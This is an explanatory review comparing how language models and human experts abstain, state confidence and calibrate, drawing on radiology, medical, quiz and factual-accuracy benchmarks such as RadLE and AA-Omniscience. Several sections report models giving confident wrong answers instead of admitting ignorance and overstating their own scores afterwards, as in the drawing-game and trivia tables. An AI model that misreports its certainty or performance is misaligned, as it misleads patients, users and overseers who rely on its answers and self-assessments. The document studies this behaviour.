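*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the RadLE test, created by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It had 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case. An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

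The models could not decline to answer without disobeying their prompt, which required a single diagnosis on one line and prohibited any statement of uncertainty. Their many wrong diagnoses therefore do not show that they failed to recognize their own uncertainty.

GPT-5's written reasoning on one case showed what may be a sign of doubt. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model, given a scan of acute appendicitis, went back and forth between two kinds of bowel obstruction, moved on to Crohn's disease, and finally settled on one of the obstructions. A reader who saw only the final line would have seen a definite and wrong diagnosis. The same update reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro, a newer model, scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three automated runs, with the same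 cases and prompt. It was the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees.

In 2026 the lab released RadLE 2.0, which lets test-takers answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, sixteen models and a panel of radiologists read 200 cases. The models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4. A correct diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Out of a possible 2,000 points, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

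Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model and came close to the radiologists. But when confidence counted toward the score, it scored lower than Claude Fable 5, and so at least 230 points lower than the radiologists. If the radiologists were only slightly better at making diagnoses, much of their lead over Gemini 3 Pro must have come from knowing when to be confident and when to hold back. This is the best evidence in these studies that experts are better than models at handling what they don't know, rather than just knowing more.

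According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The problem was worst in models with openly available weights and models with special medical training, which tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The medical training evidently did not teach those models to be cautious.

The lab also scored how well each model handed uncertain cases to a human. This score combines how many cases a model handles alone, how reliable it is on those cases, and how well it hands over the rest. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest. Three different models therefore led on accuracy, confidence-weighted score and handover, so a hospital's choice would depend on whether a radiologist was available to take the difficult cases.

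The main score doesn't fully show how often a reader abstains, because very different habits can produce the same total. The 200 cases are worth 10 points each, or 2,000 in total. A reader who diagnoses 100 cases correctly with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the other 100 scores 1,000. So does a reader who diagnoses 150 correctly and 50 wrongly, always with full confidence. The first reader's abstention rate when not correct is 100%, and the second's is zero.

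The scoring rule may also reward something other than honest confidence. For a diagnosis with a chance p of being right, a reader who stakes w points can expect to score

wp − w(1 − p) = w(2p − 1).

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, and it grows with w. If lower confidence ratings shrink the gain and the loss equally, the best strategy is to claim full confidence in any diagnosis that is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise to say "I don't know". A radiologist who is 60% sure and honestly chooses a middling rating would then score lower on average than one who claims full confidence. The Brier score used in the forecasting tournament does not reward overstating confidence. Radiologists are used to expressing degrees of doubt, so the rule may have lowered their scores, in which case their true advantage is larger than the measured one.

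The radiologists could also have scored much higher. If they had matched the 83% accuracy of the first version and been fully confident in every diagnosis, they would have scored (0.83 − 0.17) × 2,000 = 1,320. They scored about 330 points lower, so they must have made more mistakes on these cases, been less sure of their correct diagnoses, or abstained fairly often.

### Unequal conditions

Very few experts took part in these studies. Nine people answered the biology questions in LitQA2, and their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the margin of error on their average is about 9 points in either direction. Avnat and colleagues call all six people who took the medical test medical experts, but four of them were students. Researchers can test models on as many questions as they can write. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks,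 and recruiting enough specialists to answer even a fraction of them would cost far more than running another model.

On LitQA2, experts and models could both search the literature. On the laboratory tasks, the models in the comparison had no search tool, but the experts may have had one. *EMBL AI Librarian* does not describe how the experts worked, but Skarlinski and colleagues mention that they sometimes combined their LitQA2 quizzes with similar ones for other parts of the benchmark. If the same arrangements applied to the laboratory tasks, the experts had a week and access to the internet. That would help to explain their higher accuracy. It would also have made it easier for them to tell when they didn't know an answer, because searching for an hour and finding nothing is good evidence of that, and a model answering from memory has no such evidence. The gap between the experts' 45% and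 GPT-5.4's 28% may therefore overstate how much better the experts are at recognizing what they don't know.

But a search can also mislead, because a person who finds a paper on nearly the right topic may use it to answer a question she would otherwise have left blank. The LitQA2 results fit this, since the people tested were free to search and still answered wrongly about three times as often as they abstained. Their pay could explain the results equally well. Separating the two explanations would require testing experts with and without sources, under the same penalty for errors.

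The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Draft questions for LitQA2 were tested on ChatGPT to make sure that models could not easily answer them, and the first RadLE collected cases that separate experts from novices. Both choices lower the models' accuracy and leave them with more questions they should decline. The abstention rate when not correct partly allows for this, but on questions designed to defeat them, models may also be unusually likely to answer wrongly instead of declining. The test-makers did not similarly screen for questions that experts get wrong with confidence.

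All the tests that compared abstentions told the answerers they could abstain, and usually listed that option with the other answers, so they don't show how often people or models would decline without being told they could. A patient who asks a chatbot what a scan shows does not add that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, and GPT-5.4's 75 wrong answers out of 91 suggest that a model may seldom abstain unless told it can. Experts might also abstain less without the option, or refer the question to someone else.

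Because so few studies have measured experts and models on the same test, some researchers assume how experts would score. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 on questions that combine text and images, some of them unanswerable. It scored them with a correlation coefficient on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The paper sets an expert level of about 0.83, though no expert took the test, and reports that no model, in any arrangement, closed even half the gap to it. The researchers estimated human accuracy on the answerable questions from earlier results. For the unanswerable ones, they assumed a human success rate of 98.5%, which they describe as conservative. That figure is generous, given that experts tested by other researchers abstained on fewer than half of the questions they failed to get right. However, experts may find it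 easier to spot a question that has no answer than one whose answer they happen not to know.

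## Are models more overconfident than people when they state their confidence?

Someone who doesn't say "I don't know" can still say "I'm 60% sure", which helps a listener if the figure is roughly right. Chatbots from 2023 to early 2025 judged their own scores about as accurately as ordinary people judged theirs, though the chatbots were more consistently overconfident. Experienced quiz players and senior doctors did better than models, but their tests favoured them in some ways and measured confidence less directly.

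### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points on those answers. Suppose it also gives ten answers at 30% confidence and gets five right, so it is underconfident by 20 points on those. Over all twenty answers, its average confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 55%. Its overall overconfidence appears to be only 5 points because the two errors mostly cancel.

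Researchers therefore often report the expected calibration error. They group the answers by stated confidence, take the size of the gap in each group regardless of its direction, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. Here it is

(10/20) × 0.30 + (10/20) × 0.20 = 0.25.

Overconfidence can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses four, a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 80%. A model that estimates its chance at 90% will answer, but if the true chance is 60%, it loses an average of one point per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1).

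Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that states 60% for all ten of its answers and gets six right is perfectly calibrated, but a listener cannot use its stated confidence to tell which six are right. Another model states 95% for its six right answers and 90% for its four wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a listener who noticed the pattern could discard all the errors. A common measure of discrimination, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores 1.

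Older models were often almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 1,965 medical exam questions. The models' average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%, but its confidence was only 5.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it was almost no help in identifying particular mistakes.

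Differences this small give a model little basis for abstaining. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. If it had withheld every answer it scored below 8, it would have avoided only four of the 71 errors.

These figures all describe the confidence a model states when asked. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, distinguishes this from uncertainty that an observer infers, for instance from the probabilities a model assigns to the words it writes. Ordinary users see only the stated confidence.

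### Ordinary people and chatbots

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with Americans recruited online, not with experts. The five tasks were predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, recognising quick sketches in a drawing game like Pictionary, answering trivia questions, and answering questions about life at an unnamed university. In the last three, people and chatbots predicted their scores after a short practice round, did the task without feedback, and then estimated how many answers they had got right. People earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. Each chatbot did the drawing game 30 times and the trivia and university tasks 100 times each.

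The table gives the average number of correct answers. Sonnet and Haiku are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawing game (20 sketches)** | | | |
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| **Trivia (22 questions)** | | | |
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
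| Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| **University life (30 questions)** | | | |
| People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

In a drawing game, Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. ChatGPT did as well as people and predicted its score about as closely. After playing, it raised its estimate by almost three sketches, while people lowered theirs slightly.

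Both people and some models improved their estimates afterwards on some tasks, although Carnegie Mellon University's news article about the study, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations. People's average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36 in the drawing game. It fell marginally on the university questions and did not improve on trivia, where people ended up estimating a lower score than coin flips would have earned. Haiku corrected its estimates on both of the tasks it took. Sonnet's estimates improved on trivia and got worse on the university questions. ChatGPT's and Gemini's never improved, and usually got worse.

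Averaging also makes people look more accurate than most individuals are, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. On trivia, people's average prediction was within 0.4 questions of their average score, but individuals were off by 3.5 questions on average. ChatGPT was off by 3.4, almost always because its prediction was too high. Across all tasks, including estimates made before and after each task, the chatbots had smaller average errors than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, larger errors in seven and similar errors in four.

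A consistent bias is in principle easier to correct, since a user can lower the stated figure. But ChatGPT's predictions were too high by less than one question in the drawing game, about three on trivia and more than six on university life, so a user would not have known how much to subtract.

The chatbots' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people's did. The chatbots scored higher on AUROC, which measures this ability, in 10 of 28 comparisons, lower in four and about the same in the other 14. People scored 0.79 on the sketches. On trivia they scored only 0.50, meaning their confidence was no guide to whether an answer was right, while Sonnet scored 0.65.

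Repeated runs of one chatbot resemble one another far more than different people do, so 100 runs are weaker evidence than 100 participants. Cash and colleagues also point out that they compared average people with some of the best models available, and that experts might make a fairer comparison.

### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Measured overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, without a human comparison group. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the answers right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and underconfident on easier science questions.

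To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The model then stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, but the real chance was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the real chance was 92%.

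Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than performance does. The internists who were almost as confident on hard cases as on easy ones showed an extreme form of it.

If a model finds a test harder than people do, it may look more overconfident even if it is no worse at judging its own performance. This could explain some of Gemini's failure in the drawing game, but not the trivia results, where ChatGPT outscored people and still overestimated its score by more than they did.

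Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering stated their confidence much more accurately on the life-expectancy questions. Five models sold as reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average against a real chance of 54.2%, while six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. However, Michael and colleagues left out the plainest expressions of doubt. They discarded 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned how to score them.

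### Experienced quiz players

Quiz players are a more demanding comparison, because they practise deciding when they know enough to answer and find out at once whether they were right. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz in which a moderator reads out clues to a single answer, from hard to easy, and either side can interrupt by buzzing. Buzzing early beats the opponent but risks a wrong answer, which loses points, so after each clue each side must decide whether to answer or wait.

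Seventeen teams of experienced players and three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, played 93 matches with 243 questions. The models tended to buzz with wrong answers more often than the human teams and with right answers less often. GPT-4 was especially prone to buzz early, when the clues contained little information. Some of the models' errors were stranger than people's. For a question about *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered with a theorem in number theory and a children's novel.

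Greater knowledge does not fully explain the players' advantage. In a separate survey of 15 players, all but the top quarter were less accurate than the best models for most of each question. But when players had the right answer, they were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while the models stayed below 45%. Players were also typically less likely than the models to buzz when they were wrong.

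But the questions put the models at a disadvantage. As they worked, the writers could see the guesses and confidence of GPT-3.5, an older model, and were encouraged to use clues that drew confident wrong guesses from it. Nobody screened the questions for clues that would do the same to people. The researchers also decided when each model buzzed, by applying a threshold to the probabilities it assigned to its words. They set each model's threshold using older quiz questions that were not designed to fool models, so it could easily have been too low for these questions.

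When Sung and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each guess, the results were still poor. GPT-4o had the best Brier score of six models, at 0.266, but stating 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. The human players did not state percentages, so there is no human score for comparison.

Sung and colleagues also devised a measure, CALSCORE, that gives more weight to a model's calibration on the early clues, before most human teams have found the answer. Users are least likely to catch a model's errors at that stage.

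The results varied a lot among both players and models. The strongest teams clearly beat every model, but some teams did not. In every subject, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human players, and GPT-4 had a worse one.

### Doctors weighing new evidence

A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by McCoy and colleagues compared models with practising doctors on the script concordance test, which medical schools have used for decades. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new piece of information and asks how much it counts for or against that diagnosis or treatment. For example, if a doctor suspects pneumonia, learning that the patient has a high fever should make it more likely, while learning that the patient once broke a wrist should make no difference. The score depends on how well an answer agrees with those of an expert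 panel.

For *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the PcMED Project assembled 750 questions and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%, and GPT-4o scored 63.9%. The better models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

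The models chose answers at the extremes of the scale too often. They also tended to change their assessment when new information should have made no difference. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

It is unclear how the study affects the case for reasoning models. Reasoning models overused strong answers, and in the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5% against GPT-4o's 63.6%. But o3, also a reasoning model, later came first. Judging how far a fact should shift a diagnosis may also be a different skill from stating the chance that one's own answer is right, a task reasoning models did well on in Michael and colleagues' study.

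A high score on this test means agreeing with experts, who may be wrong. If the panel overreacts to some kinds of evidence, the test favors doctors who overreact in the same way over models that don't. This could happen, because information with no diagnostic value can make clinicians more confident too. The test is good evidence that models respond to new facts more strongly than senior doctors do, but weaker evidence that the doctors' responses are well calibrated.

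### The most accurate model and the best calibrated

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models, but no doctors, 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
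| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third in accuracy and first in calibration, though its lead over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful. GPT-5 did well on both, so accuracy and calibration do not seem to conflict. Calibration also depended on the subject. The average calibration error across the models was 0.041 for questions about the skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

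Boie and colleagues suggest that a model that accurately flags its uncertainty may be preferable to a more accurate one that makes confident mistakes, but that would depend on someone using the flags. If every answer goes straight to a patient, Gemini 2.5's two extra correct answers per hundred probably matter more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's better calibration. If a doctor checks the low-confidence answers, Claude could be the better choice, but that depends on how well each model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error does not measure.

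## How much do models differ from one another, and are they getting better at abstaining?

In late 2026, on hard factual questions that leading models failed to get right, one model gave a wrong answer 4% of the time and another about 70% of the time, so no single rate describes language models in general. These figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of expert-level facts that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, evaluates new models as they come out, so its results also show whether models are getting better at abstaining.

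### How the test counts wrong answers

The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Models answer in their own words, without a web search. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, which has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had already published, wrote new ones and corrected some ambiguous ones. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

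Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The partly correct answers can make this rate a poor guide to how often a model abstains. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the first version of the test. The model attempted 93.4% of all the questions and got 67.2% right, so in every 100 questions it declined 6.6 and failed to get 32.8 right. It therefore abstained on only 20% of the questions it didn't get right. Another 7% were presumably partly correct, which would account for the rest of the 27.4% not counted as hallucinations.

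### The newest results

On v1.1, Artificial Analysis reports the lowest hallucination rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon has the highest net score (correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions) at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

These figures are enough to work out the rest. If Fable 5.1 got 68% right and its net score is 46, it got 22% wrong. That is 22 of the 32 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, or about 69%. For Carbon, let a be its accuracy and h its hallucination rate. The share of wrong answers is h(1 − a), so

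net score = a − h(1 − a), which gives a = (net score + h)/(1 + h).

With a net score of 0.54 and h = 0.11, Carbon's accuracy comes to about 59%.

| Per 100 questions, approximately | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly correct | 37 | 10 |
| **Precision** | 93% | 76% |
| **Hallucination rate** | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is more useful if a wrong answer does more than roughly half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

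Carbon also seems to choose well which questions to decline. If Fable 5.1 withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as Carbon does, it would have about 48 right and 15 wrong, compared with Carbon's 59 and 5. In the medical test of early 2024, Claude 3 Opus declined a similar share of the questions, but its precision was only a few points higher than GPT-4's, which declined almost none. The two tests are very different, and these scores don't show what Carbon would have answered on the questions it declined. Still, the comparison suggests that the best newer models are both more ready to decline questions and better at picking which ones.

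Argon is the most cautious of the leading models, with between two and four wrong answers per 100 questions, but its caution also means fewer correct answers. It isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 46 and, by the same formula, its accuracy is at most about 49%. Someone who used it would go without a correct answer at least half of the time.

Chance can't explain gaps this large. Fable 5.1 missed about 960 of the 3,000 questions, so the margin of error on its hallucination rate is about three percentage points. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain them. When the company launched v1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the questions it was publishing with their scores on the ones it kept private, and the difference averaged 0.2 points.

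Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with a system that passes requests that trigger Anthropic's safety filters to another Claude model, so the scores reflect more than one model. Without this system, some safety refusals would probably have counted as questions not attempted, making Fable 5.1 look more willing to admit ignorance than it is.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now rank first and second on factual accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Accuracy alone doesn't show whether either model abstains or guesses when it lacks an answer.

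### Why the model that knows most may rarely abstain

A lucky guess raises a model's accuracy and a wrong one doesn't lower it, so a model can move up the accuracy ranking by having more knowledge or by guessing more often instead of abstaining.

Claude Fable 5.1 may have done some of each. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, got 65.4% right on the first version of the test, with a hallucination rate of 63.6%. That works out to about 22.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 23.8 for Fable 5.1. The newer model gave 1.8 more correct answers per 100 and 1.8 more wrong ones, which Artificial Analysis notes cancel out in the net score. Fable 5 could have produced the same result without learning anything, by answering another 3.6 questions per 100 and getting half of them right. Testing this would require making both models answer every question, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with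 their students.

Learning can also raise a model's hallucination rate even when it gives no more wrong answers. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. If it instead learns the answers to ten of the questions it got wrong, its rate falls to 10/30, or 33%.

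This effect accounts for some of Fable 5.1's apparent decline. If it had given as many wrong answers as Fable 5, its higher accuracy would still have raised the rate from 63.6% to about 67%. Its extra wrong answers account for the rest of the rise to 72.6%.

The reverse happens with very small models. At one point, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis had reported on the first version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. As its name indicates, this model has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. In a report on the launch of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) observed that accuracy generally rises with size among models whose parameters are public. MiniCPM5-1B therefore probably knew few of the answers and declined to answer nearly all the other questions. That makes it safe to consult on these questions,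 but not very useful.

Size alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains, though. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test, Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time, and a better net score than some larger models. Llama 3.1 8B, with about one-fiftieth as many parameters, declined at about the same rate in *KGHaluBench*, abstaining on about half of the entities it couldn't describe correctly. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tests differ, but Meta's post-training could plausibly have shaped how often both models abstain.

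### Earlier warnings about larger and reasoning models

Results from 2024 and 2025 suggested that progress would make models less willing to abstain. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared successive models in three families: BLOOM, OpenAI's GPT and Meta's LLaMA. The researchers tested them on tasks including addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more post-training avoided far fewer questions and got more right, but they also gave more plausible but wrong answers.

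Wrong answers increased as abstentions fell, which shows that errors had replaced some of the abstentions. The drop in abstentions would not be a concern if the models had learned the answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench* and found that training a model to reason reduced its ability to abstain by 24% on average. The loss appeared even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects such training concentrates on. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. If a problem lacks a necessary number, a model trained to reason may assume a value and give a neat solution anyway.

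Newer models show that neither pattern is inevitable. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score on v1.1 and declines to answer most of the questions it can't answer correctly. It and Argon had the lowest hallucination rates among the leading models, even though Artificial Analysis ran both at their "high" setting, which lets a model reason at length.

But the questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers, so we can infer little from Argon's 4% about how it would handle the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. The finding about reasoning models could still hold for unanswerable questions.

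*PhantomBench* covers a third case, invented concepts. These test willingness to abstain more cleanly than AA-Omniscience, where knowledge and caution both affect the figures. The manual check in *PhantomBench* also found false information in some abstentions, which is another reason not to take very low hallucination rates at face value. If a grader on AA-Omniscience counts a similar reply as not attempted, the false information doesn't affect the model's hallucination rate.

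### From one release to the next

Over the past year, developers have moved in different directions. The table compares three models with their predecessors on the first version of AA-Omniscience.

| New model | Predecessor | Change in accuracy | Change in hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 | up 7 points | 36% to 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | up 1.8 points | 63.6% to 72.6% |
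| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | up 4 points | 92% to 51% |

All three know more than the models they replaced, or at least answer more questions correctly. Only OpenAI's became more willing to abstain.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it didn't get right, so it almost never declined. GPT-6 Astra got more questions right and gave a wrong answer to about half of the rest, so it gave at least 45% fewer wrong answers than Sol. If Astra had only declined more often, it would also have lost some correct answers. It gave more correct answers, so OpenAI must have improved the model's knowledge, its judgement of when to answer, or both.

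Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model's hallucination rate can rise just because it learns more, but Opus 5 also gave at least two more wrong answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.8. This follows from the two models' hallucination rates and from Opus 5's accuracy, which was below Fable 5's 65.4%. Opus 5 also gave seven more correct answers per 100 questions, so many users would still prefer it.

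Google's models changed the most. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of 40 models, at 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%, or about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions. About a year later, Google's Carbon gave about five wrong answers per 100 questions on v1.1 of the benchmark, with an accuracy of about 59%.

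Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the change of questions is unlikely to explain much of a fall from 88% to 11%. Models had mostly answered correctly the questions that the company removed for being too easy, and correct answers don't count toward the hallucination rate. Fable 5.1's rate was 72.6% on the first version and about 69% on the second.

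As a result, Google has replaced Anthropic as the developer with the lowest hallucination rates. When Jackson and colleagues published their first results, Anthropic had the three lowest rates, with Claude 4.5 Haiku below 30% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both at 48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times Haiku's. Google now has the two lowest rates on v1.1, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time when it doesn't get a question right. Someone who chose Claude in 2025 because it was readier to admit ignorance, and then upgraded to each new flagship, would now have a model that admits it less often.

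In those first results, the leading model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A model's average score can therefore mislead someone who uses the model for only one subject.

### Fewer errors, but no common direction

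Whether models are getting better depends on whether we count their wrong answers or measure their willingness to abstain. The difference shows when we compare the results of Gemini 3 Pro and the two Claude Fable models, all among the most accurate of their time, on the first version of the test.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 88% | 41 |
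| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |

Fable 5.1, the most knowledgeable model in September 2026, gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, the most knowledgeable model in November 2025. With Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88%, Fable 5.1 would have given about 29 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is about 12 fewer than Gemini 3 Pro gave and about five more than Fable 5.1 actually gave. Its greater knowledge therefore accounts for about 12 of the 17, and its greater willingness to abstain for the other five.

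Willingness to abstain, by contrast, shows no steady trend across the industry. The lowest hallucination rate among well-known models has fallen from just under 30% to 4%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, still had a rate of 92%, slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's the year before. The range has widened mainly because some models have become much more cautious while others have not.

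The experts who took the biology and medical tests abstained on between about a quarter and 45% of the questions they didn't get right. They weren't tested on the AA-Omniscience questions, so only a rough comparison is fair. Fable 5.1, at about 20%, falls below the experts' range. Argon and Carbon are almost certainly well above it, unless nearly all their replies that were neither right nor wrong were partly correct rather than abstentions.

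## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Pretraining teaches a model to write plausible text whether or not it has the facts, and much of post-training then rewards it for answering. Some developers train their models not to guess, which helps explain why models differ so much in how often they say "I don't know."

### Learning to predict text

During pretraining, a model learns to give each text a probability close to how often such text occurs. It learns only from examples of real writing, without labels saying which statements are true. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model trained this way should produce some false statements even if its training data contain none.

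A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know" or by copying text from its training data. But neither behavior would match the variety of real language, so pretraining doesn't produce them. To match that variety, a model has to write new sentences, which requires some way of telling valid ones from plausible errors.

The proof makes this precise by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a judge who receives a mixture of texts, half of them valid examples of real writing and half random picks from all the plausible errors, and has to tell them apart. Let V be the number of possible valid texts and E the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues use the language model itself as the judge. It accepts a text if the model gives that text a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. If the judge mislabels a share m of the texts, then the share of errors in the model's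 own writing is at least

2m − V/E − δ.

In words, a model makes errors at least about twice as often when it writes text as when it judges whether text is correct. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's text that lie above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave those texts too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

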